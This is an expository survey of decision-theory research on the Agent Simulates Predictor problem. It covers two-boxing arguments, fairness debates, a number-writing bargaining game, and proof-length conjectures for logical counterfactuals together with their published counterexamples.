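An agent with enough time to simulate the predictor leaves with $1,000, even though it proved nothing false and chose the action with the highest payoff it could prove. Decision theorists disagree about whether it made a mistake. Some attribute the loss to the situation, which was already bad when the agent chose, while others attribute it to the agent's way of reasoning, which made the situation bad.

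### The box is already empty

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) ranks its actions by what they would cause. Its choice can't change what the predictor did earlier, so it takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000. In ASP the agent also knows that the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing would get it nothing.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends two-boxing in a similar case, a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes. His *On Functional Decision Theory* grew out of a referee report on a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended each action, and it takes one box even when it can see what is in both. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this choice by arguing that such agents end up richer.

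Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents we compare. Among agents who see a million in the box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among agents who see an empty box. One-boxers do better on average only if we pool the two groups, because more of them see a full box. Schwarz accepts that the pooled figure matters to an engineer who has to pick one decision rule for an agent's whole life. To test decision theories, though, Schwarz prefers to ask how well each does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and admits to having no proof that this test is better.

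The engineer doesn't always have reason to choose FDT either, since someone might offer bad options to FDT agents and good ones to CDT agents. An engineer can also get cooperation by changing what an agent wants. Two copies of a CDT agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma will both cooperate if each cares as much about the other's sentence as about its own. Such an agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

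A commenter objected that if the predictor never errs, no two-boxer ever sees a full box, so half of Schwarz's comparison concerns something impossible. Schwarz answered that the predictors in these examples are reliable but fallible. That answer doesn't work for the formal versions of ASP, because a predictor with a sound theory never proves that a two-boxer will one-box, and so never fills the box for a two-boxer. The other half of the comparison still holds. An agent that one-boxes for reasons the predictor can't follow finds an empty box and gets nothing, while a two-boxer in front of the same box gets $1,000.

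### Why the box is empty

The causal defence of taking both boxes starts from the fact that one box is already empty. But the predictor left it empty because it could work out that this agent would take both. An agent that reasoned differently, in a way the predictor could follow, would have found a million in it.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs to argue against causal reasoning. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent assumes the other program cooperates with some fixed probability p. Cooperating yields 2p, and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. The agent therefore defects whatever p is, and so does its copy, so each gets 1 when it could have had 2. The agent's comparison relies on an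 impossible case, in which two identical programs return different answers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a counterfactual should change the output of the agent's algorithm wherever that algorithm runs.

They also point out that CDT agents would avoid this result if they could. If a CDT agent can rewrite itself before being copied, it will make itself cooperate, because the change affects both copies. If it can rewrite itself only after being copied, it won't want to, because the change wouldn't affect the other copy.

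The timing matters for ASP, where the predictor may have read the agent's code long before the agent acts. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has a copy of an agent's original code. The blackmailer can release a virus that would cost each side $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that predictably refuses to pay never faces the virus. Suppose that after the blackmailer has copied the code, but before the blackmailer decides whether to release the virus, a CDT agent gets the chance to make itself refuse. The agent declines, because it thinks the change would not affect what the blackmailer infers from the old code. Depending on how it models the situation, it might even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

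This argument doesn't settle ASP, because the agent in ASP isn't a causal reasoner. UDT's counterfactuals already change the algorithm's output wherever the algorithm runs, but the predictor in ASP doesn't run it. To show the agent its mistake, a critic of two-boxing would need a counterfactual in which the forecast changes with the action even though the agent has already computed the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein say no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals exists. Until someone has one, the case against two-boxing in ASP rests on the fact that a different agent would have left with $1,000,000.

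A comment on Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) suggests that the agent could use this result directly. The agent would simulate two versions of itself, one that two-boxes and one that one-boxes "for whatever reason", see that the second does better, and copy it. But copying helps only if the predictor can foresee it. An agent that copies the one-boxer after finding its own box empty gets nothing.

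*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise by treating one-boxing as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. A causal theorist could then accept that the agent has a reason to one-box while still holding that two-boxing has the better consequences.

### An agent that can't vouch for the predictor

Another possible defense of two-boxing is that the agent can't prove the predictor's theory is consistent, in either Slepnev's model or LaVictoire's. For all the agent can prove, the forecast is worthless. It would then have no reason to expect a full box to go with one-boxing, and it might as well take the $1,000.

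A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* grants that one could argue this way but calls the agent's theorems "still worrisome". The agent proves the discouraging theorem A = 1 → U = 0 but not A = 1 → U = 1,000,000. We would expect it to prove neither if it were merely unsure about the predictor, and both if the trouble were spurious proofs.

In LaVictoire's version this imbalance is unavoidable. PA proves that the box is empty and that one-boxing yields $0. If PA also proved that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, these theorems would imply A ≠ 1, and PA would then prove that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for a proof of that payoff first, so it would one-box and get nothing, and PA's theorem that A ≠ 1 would be false.

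Removing the agent's ignorance would not make it one-box either. As the previous section argued, an agent with enough time to simulate the predictor still takes both boxes when its axioms are strong enough to prove the predictor's theory sound. So the lack of a consistency proof can't be what justifies two-boxing. The agent takes both boxes because it knows what the box contains, which is the causal theorist's reason for doing so.

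An agent that knew the forecast and knew it was correct would know its own action before choosing. The philosopher David Lewis considered decisions made with foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". *Decision and foreknowledge* quotes this remark but argues that such decisions pose no new problem for CDT. They do pose one for a proof-based agent, because once it has proved which action it will take, it can prove any payoff for the alternative.

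### Whether the problem is fair

No agent does well in every problem, since someone can always design a world that punishes it. The paper on FDT describes one that punishes every agent not built to choose in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds to the agent's decision, regardless of how the agent reached it.

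In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong doubted that ASP passes the same test. Leong's reason was that the predictor can forecast only agents with simple enough algorithms, so the algorithm seems to matter as well as the decision.

Leong is right about the definition, because two programs can take the same action and get different payoffs. Suppose the predictor searches proofs of up to N symbols and leaves the box empty if none of them shows that the program one-boxes. The program `return 1` one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Now take the program from the first section that checks whether even numbers are sums of two primes, and change it to return 1 if they all pass. It also one-boxes, but unless N is enormous or someone finds a short proof about prime numbers, the predictor can't foresee this and the program gets nothing.

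This unfairness is milder than the alphabetical world's. The predictor doesn't favor any decision theory, and any program gets the million if there is a short enough proof that it one-boxes. An agent can meet that condition by being easy to predict.

Schwarz objects to this definition of fairness and sees no neutral one under which FDT always does best. A causal theorist can say that even the ordinary Newcomb problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. If Schwarz is right, calling ASP unfair can't settle whether two-boxing is a mistake, since the two sides will disagree about which problems are fair.

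Slepnev replied to Leong that he had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, all basically equivalent: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. ASP fits none of them, and Slepnev agreed that it seems unfair in spirit. He had not managed to define a fair class for programs without oracles.

Jessica Taylor disagreed. She imagined a long series of ASP problems in which the agent and the predictor both know the results of all the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It will eventually learn any regular pattern in the agent's choices, whatever its source code, so only the agent's policy matters. This makes ASP fair by changing what the predictor relies on. Slepnev's predictor has no earlier rounds to learn from, and the program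 that checks even numbers would still get nothing from it.

Wei Dai questioned the point of the classification, arguing that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that ASP captures something about bargaining. Leong replied that real situations can be unfair too, and that losing out through greater predictive power is "just life" when other agents are involved. Dai saw no reason to exclude a problem that a decision theory might solve without doing worse elsewhere. Dai proposed that an agent could have one theory for problems like ASP and another for the rest, and first work out which kind it faces. Leong suspected that success in ASP would make the agent do worse in other problems. The proposal also depends on the predictor, which reasons about the whole agent and fills the box only if it can follow both the sorting step and the theory the agent then applies.

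### Writing down a number

The bargaining problem Dai had in mind is the number-writing game from the first section. The human and the agent each write a number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number they wrote only if the sum is at most 10. The agent simulates the human, so it always writes the best reply to the human's number. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 post, but Dai could not find it there and believed he had been the first to describe it.

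| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0 | $10 |
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 8 | 2 | $8 | $2 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 if the agent writes 0, otherwise $0 | $0 |

The human can fill in this table without simulating anything, because they know that the agent predicts well and wants money. The human gets whatever number they write, up to 9, so 9 is better than any smaller number. Writing 10 is risky because the agent then gets nothing whatever it writes, and the outcome depends on how it breaks the tie. The human therefore writes 9 and the agent writes 1.

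If neither player could predict the other, any split of the $10 would be stable, meaning neither player could gain by changing only their own number. The agent's ability to predict the human leads to a split that is almost the worst for the agent. Soares and Fallenstein say the human has a kind of "epistemic high ground".

Commenters on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* disagreed about the source of this advantage. One held that the human in effect makes a binding commitment, because the agent can see that the human won't write anything else. Another replied that the human only makes a move, and also predicts the agent correctly. A third pointed out that the result would be the same if the human showed the number and left the room. On each account, the agent's number depends on the human's, while the human chooses 9 without first simulating the agent's reply.

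The human can gain by writing the larger number even if the agent predicts imperfectly. In a smaller version of the game, the numbers run from 0 to 3, and each player in practice chooses between 1 and 2. A human who writes 1 gets $1 for certain. A human who writes 2 gets $2 if the agent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the agent wrongly expects a 1 and writes 2. If the agent is right with probability p, writing 2 earns $2p on average, which is more than $1 whenever the agent is right more than half the time.

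One commenter compared the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver. If the agent always writes 5, a human who can foresee this writes 5 too, and the agent gets $5 instead of $1. But against an opponent that, like the rock, writes 9 whatever the agent does, the agent gets nothing, and it should have written 1. To do well against both, the agent has to distinguish an opponent that writes 9 because it expects the agent to give in from one that would have written 9 anyway.

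### Meeting the predictor again and again

Vanessa Kosoy illustrated the same difficulty with a joke, which she called half-serious, in a discussion with Abram Demski under Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Her "predictor" is the single line `return DEFECT`, with a comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the agent will defect. No choice by the agent could affect this program, and Kosoy doubts that a sufficiently weak predictor is any different.

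Kosoy argues that an agent has to learn how a predictor behaves, normally by meeting it many times. Demski asked what Kosoy's agent would do in a repeated ASP with a predictor much slower than the agent. Kosoy answered that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent finds out that a run of one-boxing gets the box filled, and it settles on one-boxing. If the predictor looks only at the agent's source code, the agent settles on two-boxing.

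Demski then supposed that the agent cares much less about later rounds than about the present one. For example, suppose the predictor forecasts that the agent will repeat its last choice, and the agent values a dollar in the next round at d dollars now. Two-boxing gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 in the next round, so the agent two-boxes if 1,000,000d is less than 1,000, or d is below 0.001. An agent that discounts by 5% a year would two-box only if the rounds were about 135 years apart.

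Kosoy thought such an agent should two-box because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later, so one-boxing would get it less of what it wants by its own weighting. Demski thought discounting didn't explain the choice. The two-boxer can imagine one-boxing as a strategy and regret not having it, and if that regret were properly defined, a learning agent could come to one-box.

Demski accepted Kosoy's answer for a predictor whose first guess is random or fixed. But suppose the predictor and the agent can both think before the first round, and the predictor is likely to be right from the start. A predictable one-boxer then gets $1,000,000 in the first round and a two-boxer gets $1,000. Even an agent that cared only about that round would prefer the million, so steep discounting can't be its reason for two-boxing. The same holds for an agent's last meeting with a predictor. If the agent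 can tell which meeting is the last, the reason to one-box may also disappear in the round before, and then in earlier ones.

Kosoy doubted that the predictor could be both much weaker than the agent and right in the first round, since the agent could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but had no motive to. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor was reliable. If the agent had learned this from meetings with other predictors, it would also have learned to one-box. An agent that starts out ignorant can't discount the future steeply, because it would have no time to learn.

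The two came closer to agreeing when Demski suggested that the agent might decide early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still simulate it. Kosoy described a repeated game in which this could work. In each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate what the agent will do. It succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs more computing power than the predictor has. If it fails, it might, for example, assume that the agent will defect. The agent can learn that the predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and runs no such programs. It can also learn exactly how the predictor responds to each of its states, but that knowledge alone guarantees only the payoff for mutual defection. Kosoy therefore expects the agent to learn that using its extra computing power lowers its payoff, and to settle on cooperation, provided that it can't exploit the predictor.

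## Whether the shortest proof gives the right counterfactual

The chicken rule and the careful search orders both change the agent. Another approach is to identify which of the many provable conditionals about an action are real counterfactuals, so that an agent could ignore the rest. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that a statement ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of a statement φ if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, where ¬ψ means "not ψ".

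The conjecture gives the right answer in the simple world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. Anyone who reads the code can prove A = 1 → U = 5 in a few lines. The obvious proof of A = 1 → U ≠ 5 is longer, because it must first show that the agent does not take action 1, which requires writing out the agent's whole run. The conjecture would also suit an agent with little time, which could search proofs from the shortest up, find the right answer first and stop there. Slepnev's long computation in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* casts some doubt on the conjecture, because it can make the genuine proof longer than the spurious one.

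Most people at the workshop thought that the conjecture had to be false. When they failed to find a good counterexample, they began to call it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant deliberately left three of its terms undefined:

- "Legitimate counterfactual consequence" has no formal definition, and a good one would solve many open problems in decision theory. Garrabrant gave examples instead. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I two-box", whether or not I am a two-boxer.
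- "Much shorter" can mean half as long for the time being. A definition that allowed any computable gap would have prevented a single pair of sentences from refuting the conjecture.
- "Shortest proof" depends on the proof system. Garrabrant wanted to exclude cases where PA does not prove φ → ¬ψ, but a stronger theory proves it in a few lines, and those lines are the reason why ψ seems wrong.

The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition. It does not cover counterfactuals for which neither proof is much shorter than the other.

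### A world that depends on the consistency of PA

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample soon afterwards and simplified it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def agent():
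    if PA proves "agent() == 1 implies world() == 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

PA is consistent, so we would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0. The argument, carried out in PA, is as follows:

1. Suppose that A = 1 and U ≠ 0. The world pays 0 for action 1 if PA is inconsistent, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves A = 1 → U = 10.
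3. PA can check that proof and follow the agent's code, so it also proves A = 1. It therefore proves U = 10.
4. If PA proved A = 1 → U = 0 as well, it would prove U = 0 and be inconsistent, contrary to line 1. So PA does not prove A = 1 → U = 0.
5. This means that we can add "A = 1 and U ≠ 0" to PA as an axiom without creating a contradiction. But lines 1 to 4 started from that very axiom. The extended theory therefore proves its own consistency.
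6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the extended theory is inconsistent. So PA refutes "A = 1 and U ≠ 0", which amounts to proving A = 1 → U = 0.

PA does not prove the opposite, A = 1 → U ≠ 0. If it did, it would prove A ≠ 1. PA also proves that if it were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

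One implication thus has a proof and the other has none. According to the conjecture, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0, and by the same reasoning PA would have been inconsistent. The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5, while a program consisting of the line `return 1` would get 10 in the same world.

Eisenstat considers whether our intuition is wrong. It is unclear what an impossible world would be like, so one might, for example, spread probability over both payoffs. But the conjecture gives the less plausible payoff with certainty. A commenter offered a partial defence, in which the agent regards its own free choice as the cause of PA's inconsistency, though the commenter mostly didn't believe it.

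The example comes close to the cases that Garrabrant wanted to exclude, because PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" proves A = 1 → U = 10 directly from the world's code. Moving to that theory only postpones the problem, because Eisenstat points out that the example also works for theories that extend PA. We can rewrite the agent and the world to use the stronger theory, and the proof then needs that theory's own consistency, which the theory can't prove.

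### Reasoning from the action back to its cause

Eisenstat's main evidence that the payoff of 0 is wrong is line 2, which reasons from the action back to the proof search that produced it. He calls this step "causally backwards". The step is logically valid, because the agent could not have returned 1 in any other way. But when we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1, we normally hold fixed the facts that led up to the action and consider only what would follow from it.

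Causal models have a standard way to compute counterfactuals. They represent each event as a node in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. To find out what an action would do, we cut the arrows that lead into its node, set the node to the action, and recompute only the nodes downstream. Eisenstat complains that logic has no good equivalent of this procedure.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* says an equivalent would need a node for each algorithm, and the physical actions of every machine that runs the algorithm would depend on that node. But someone would have to recognise the agent's copies, even if their code is disguised or in another programming language. It is also unclear how a change should spread to an algorithm that never mentions the agent but whose output tends to match the agent's, such as a predictor that uses an imperfect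 model.

A later sketch tries to build such a graph out of proofs, with statements as nodes and single steps of inference as links. To suppose a false statement true, one cuts enough links that no proof can bypass the supposition. Cutting a single statement is not enough, since the same proofs could go through its double negation. The sketch leaves open which set of statements to cut for a given supposition.

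### The same failure with a length bound

In the first version of the counterexample, one of the two implications has no proof, so one could object that it is meaningless to call the other's proof shorter. Eisenstat answers this objection in a second version, which keeps the same world but limits the agent's search to proofs of up to n symbols.

The wrong implication, A = 1 → U = 0, still has a proof similar to the one above. The proof includes n but not the steps of a search, so its length grows only with log n, the number of symbols needed to write n. Raising n from a million to a trillion adds six digits wherever n appears.

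The right implication, A = 1 → U = 10, has no proof of up to n symbols. If it had one, the agent would find it and take action 1, and U would have to be both 10 and 0. PA does prove the implication with a longer proof, which works through the agent's failed search and concludes that A ≠ 1, so the implication holds because its "if" part is false. With n at a trillion, any proof of it has more than a trillion symbols. PA therefore proves both implications, but the wrong one has by far the shorter proof, and even the long proof of the right one gives the correct payoff for a spurious reason.

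When the shortest proof gives the wrong counterfactual, a bounded agent cannot correct the mistake by searching up to its limit, because the proof of the right implication is longer than that limit. Raising the limit creates a different agent, and the proof of its right implication is again too long.

### An agent that can take the action only by playing chicken

Benja Fallenstein had found a related example, in which an agent protected by the chicken rule still takes the worse action. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. Action 1 looks like the better choice, because if PA proves that the agent does not take it, the agent does not, so an agent that takes action 1 always receives 10.

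Fallenstein used an agent that searches from the highest outcome down, which has much the same effect as the chicken rule. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies the rule as an explicit first step, so the argument is shorter for that agent. Let X be the statement "if A = 1, then PA proves A ≠ 1".

1. Suppose that PA proves X. From the world's code, PA then also proves A = 1 → U = 0.
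2. Suppose that the agent nevertheless takes action 1 and PA does not prove A ≠ 1. The chicken rule was not the reason for the action, so the agent must have compared payoffs.
3. The only payoffs it can have found are 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. It would have taken action 2, which contradicts line 2.
4. So if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can follow this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

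PA therefore proves that action 1 yields 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, because if it took action 1, PA would have proved a falsehood. The program `return 1` would get 10.

Because of the chicken rule, PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1. But PA can prove that this agent would take action 1 only through the rule, which applies when there is a proof that the agent avoids the action. The world pays 0 in exactly that case. The rule protects the agent from one kind of spurious proof by making the action possible only in strange circumstances, and here the payoff depends on those circumstances.

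Fallenstein was more concerned about the absence of any warning than about the lost 5. In a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not, PA proves no payoff for either action, so we can see that the agent lacks information. In Fallenstein's world, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, which normally means the agent can solve the problem. The proof applies only to an agent that uses PA, but one could construct a similar world for an agent with a stronger theory.

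### Distances from inconsistent premises

LaVictoire worked with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell on a revised version, which he published as *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. It adds the supposition to a stronger set of axioms, even if the result is inconsistent, and compares how far each conclusion is from those axioms, rather than comparing two implications in PA.

For a set of axioms S, let d<sub>S</sub>(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The value of φ given S is

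ν<sub>S</sub>(φ) = d<sub>S</sub>(¬φ) / (d<sub>S</sub>(¬φ) + d<sub>S</sub>(φ)).

The value is 1 if S proves φ but not ¬φ, and 0 if S proves ¬φ but not φ. If S is inconsistent, it proves both, and the value is close to 1 when φ has a much shorter proof than ¬φ.

In Eisenstat's world, take as axioms PA, "PA is consistent" and A = 1. These are inconsistent, because PA proves that A = 1 would make PA inconsistent. But U = 10 has a very short proof from the world's code and the last two axioms. A proof of U = 0 has to use the second incompleteness theorem to find the contradiction. Suppose, with invented lengths, that the shortest proof of U = 10 has 200 symbols and the shortest proof of U ≠ 10 has 19,800. The value of U = 10 is then 19,800/20,000, or 0.99, and the method gives the payoff we expected. LaVictoire believed that the same reasoning worked for Fallenstein's example.

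The revised conjecture covers agents and worlds whose behaviour depends only on what is provable in PA and in a series of stronger theories. PA+1 adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. According to the conjecture, the right payoff of an action is the one that has a high value given a high enough theory in the series and the supposition that the agent takes the action. LaVictoire meant this as a way for an onlooker to judge an agent's options, and made no claim about an agent that used it to decide.

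The values resemble probabilities, but they have some odd properties:

- **Short contradictions.** If the shortest contradiction from S has N symbols, every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2), since a contradiction proves anything one step later. This seems right for supposing that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, which leaves a lot of room for reasoning, and for supposing that 1 + 1 = 3, which leaves almost none. It fits less well with history. Mathematicians reasoned sensibly from naive set theory for years before Russell found the short contradiction in it.
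- **Sums that come out too high.** Suppose that a contradiction takes 600 symbols, φ takes 300, and an unrelated θ takes 200. The value of φ is 600/900, or about 0.67. "φ and θ" takes about 500 and has a value of about 0.55, and "φ and not θ" has a value of at least 0.25. These two cases exhaust φ, but together they come to about 0.8.
- **Two payoffs at once.** A commenter proved that two different payoffs for the same action cannot both have values much above 2/3, provided that a short proof shows them to be different. They can both reach 2/3, however.

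The values also depend on which theorems the reasoner already uses as premises. People usually add useful theorems to their premises so that they can reason faster. Adding the second incompleteness theorem makes the contradiction in Eisenstat's world much easier to reach. If this shortens the proof of U ≠ 10 from 19,800 symbols to 600, the value of U = 10 drops from 0.99 to 0.75, although the world and the agent are the same. One commenter suggested measuring distance by how soon a particular search procedure reaches a statement. This would account for naive set theory, but each reasoner would then have its own counterfactuals.

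Another commenter used arithmetic to show what any measure based on contradictions leaves out. If 52 × 63 were 3,126 (it is 3,276), we would expect 51 × 63 to be 3,063, because removing one 63 lowers the total by 63. We would not expect some map to need five colours. But the false equation leads to a contradiction so quickly that both conclusions have short proofs.

### How the revised version fails

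Eisenstat refuted this proposal too. Let X be a statement that PA can neither prove nor refute in fewer than L symbols, even with the added axiom that PA is sound. For example, X could be a claim about a very remote digit of π. The agent chooses an action A and receives utility U. Action 2 gives 5, while action 1 gives 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a PA proof of A = 1 → U = 10 with fewer than L symbols, and otherwise takes action 2. No such proof exists, because it would lead to too short a proof of X, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

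Now suppose that A = 1, with the soundness of PA as an axiom. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeded, so PA proves A = 1 → U = 10. Since PA is sound, the implication is true, and therefore U = 10. This proof takes a few lines and does not depend on X. A proof of U = 0 would in effect prove that X is false, so its length should be comparable to L. The value of U = 10 is therefore close to 1 even if X is false and action 1 would have given U = 0.

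Eisenstat aimed the example at a version of the proposal that assumes soundness. LaVictoire's version assumes only consistency, but that is enough for the example to work if a finite calculation settles X, as it does for a digit of π. The successful search would mean that PA proves X. If X were false, PA would also prove its negation and so be inconsistent. The agent's length limit puts it outside the class of programs that the revised conjecture covers, but LaVictoire still added a note to the proposal conceding that this version also fails.

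As before, the fault is that the short proof starts from the action and works back to the search that must have caused it. A commenter at first defended the result as a natural inference, then recognised the step that had broken the original conjecture. He considered replacing the agent's code with the supposed action wherever it occurs in the world and running the result. That removes the backward step, but it misses a different program that decides by checking the same mathematical facts, such as `agent2()` in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem. Inferring that such a program also takes action 1 seems to require a little backward reasoning, from the agent's action to the facts that both programs depend on, so he kept the conjecture as the best available candidate. This objection to substitution has some force in ASP, where the predictor's forecast is linked to the action only through the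 agent's way of deciding.

### Counterfactual induction

Alex Appel's *Counterfactual Induction* (2019) builds proof length into a logical inductor, which sets its probabilities like prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. The usual way to find the probability of a conclusion given a supposition is to divide the probability that both are true by the probability of the supposition. But a logical inductor soon gives false statements extremely low probabilities, even if their disproofs are long. When the supposition is false, both numbers are therefore tiny, and traders can distort their ratio at very little cost.

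Appel therefore gives each supposition its own values. Let S be a finite set of assumptions, possibly contradictory. The obvious value for φ is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S and φ, divided by the length of the shortest such proof from S alone. If the shortest proof from S takes 1,000 symbols and adding φ shortens it to 50, φ gets 0.05. But if φ is unrelated to S, neither φ nor ¬φ shortens the proof, so both get 1.

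Appel's solution is to treat a modified form of this ratio as an upper limit and to allow any values between 0 and 1 that satisfy four more conditions:

1. Statements that are equivalent by propositional logic, given S, have the same value.
2. The values of φ and ¬φ add up to 1.
3. S itself has the value 1.
4. The value of "φ or ψ" is no greater than the values of φ and ψ added together.

Appel showed that some set of values meets the upper limit and the first three conditions, but could not show that any set also meets the fourth. Appel asked readers for counterexamples.

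The results can't always be probabilities. For example, if exactly one of four events happens, giving a value of 1/2 to each event, each pair and each group of three satisfies the four conditions. If the market set its prices by a probability distribution, the prices of the four groups of three would add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of those groups. The values add up to only 2, so a trader who sold one share in each group of three would always gain 1.

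A reader asked what happens if φ and ψ each have a short proof from the other. Appel answered that each then has a high value given the other, as long as neither has a short disproof. The values thus measure how closely two statements are connected without distinguishing cause from effect, so they are still wrong in Eisenstat's second example. The soundness of PA, A = 1 and U = 0 together lead to a contradiction in a few lines, while the first two alone take far longer to refute. U = 0 therefore gets a value near 0 even when action 1 would bring a payoff of 0.

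Another proposal is meant to avoid dependence on the format of proofs. It starts from the supposition and draws random sentences, with shorter ones more likely, keeping each sentence that is true of the natural numbers and consistent with those already kept. The probability of ψ is the chance that ψ follows from the final collection. The hope is that simple facts are usually drawn early, so that a conclusion with a simple proof usually follows from the collection. But A = 1 → U = 0 is also a short sentence, and it is true whenever the agent does not take action 1. If it is drawn before the facts about the world's code, the collection implies the spurious payoff. The procedure also requires knowing which sentences are true, so no computer can run it as it stands.

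Philosophical logicians study conditionals with impossible "if" parts in a separate line of work, most recently in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). They disagree about whether all such conditionals are trivially true, as Timothy Williamson holds. An agent that compares actions needs some of them to be false, because otherwise any payoff would be a correct answer for an impossible action.

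### Whether counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows

Participants in the 2015 workshop also discussed whether a counterfactual is right or wrong only relative to a state of knowledge. We know that PA is consistent, so for us action 1 in Eisenstat's world would yield 10. Someone limited to PA does not know this, so for them it might yield 0. Eisenstat was unconvinced, because a reasoner who merely lacked the information should have no answer, but PA gives a definite one. That answer implies that the agent controls whether PA is consistent.

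*Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* defends a version of the relative view. A supposition is valid for an agent only until the agent knows that it is false. An agent that has not worked out whether some large number is prime can suppose that it is, then suppose that it isn't, and trace the consequences of each. Once it knows the answer, it may no longer suppose the opposite. This prevents the agent from deriving arbitrary conclusions from a known falsehood. A commenter on *How Counterfactual Are Logical Counterfactuals* thinks there is no satisfactory treatment yet of cases like the large number, where logic settles the answer but the agent can't find it within its resource bounds.

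Soares and Fallenstein describe a contrary intuition. We can imagine how Internet security would fail if P = NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That conditional would still seem valid after someone proved that P ≠ NP. Garrabrant's example of the two-boxer relies on the same intuition, since its conditional is supposed to be right whatever the agent does.

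In ASP the relative view reproduces the problem. Once the agent has computed the forecast, it can no longer suppose that the box is full. To one-box, it would have to judge its options by what it knew before the computation, and the criterion gives it no reason to do so.

### Solving ASP without a general theory

One reader of Garrabrant's conjecture suggested working on ASP directly, because it seemed easier than finding a theory of logical counterfactuals. There is no agreed test for whether ψ is a legitimate consequence of φ, so each counterexample relies on intuition. In ASP, one can at least check whether the agent gets the million.

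The conjecture would help in ASP only if there were a short proof that if the agent one-boxes, the predictor forecasts one-boxing. Such a proof isn't guaranteed, because the predictor has to be able to follow the agent's reasoning. Choosing the shortest proof would make no difference in LaVictoire's version of ASP, where PA has no proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. When someone asked how the revised values behave in ASP, the reply was a guess that, given one-boxing, a full box and an empty box would each get about 1/2. At those values, one-boxing looks worth about $500,000, but comparing it with two-boxing also requires the values given two-boxing, which nobody in the discussion worked out.

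## What changes when the agent uses probabilities

In the formal versions of ASP so far, the agent either proves what the forecast is or has no estimate of it. An agent that uses probabilities assigns them to the possible forecasts before it finishes computing the actual one. Until it finishes, its own choice can count as evidence about what is in the opaque box, so its counterfactuals depend on when it stops computing.

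### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies that it is, so a reasoner who obeys the theory must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this standard with one that a computer can meet, and describes it as a market.

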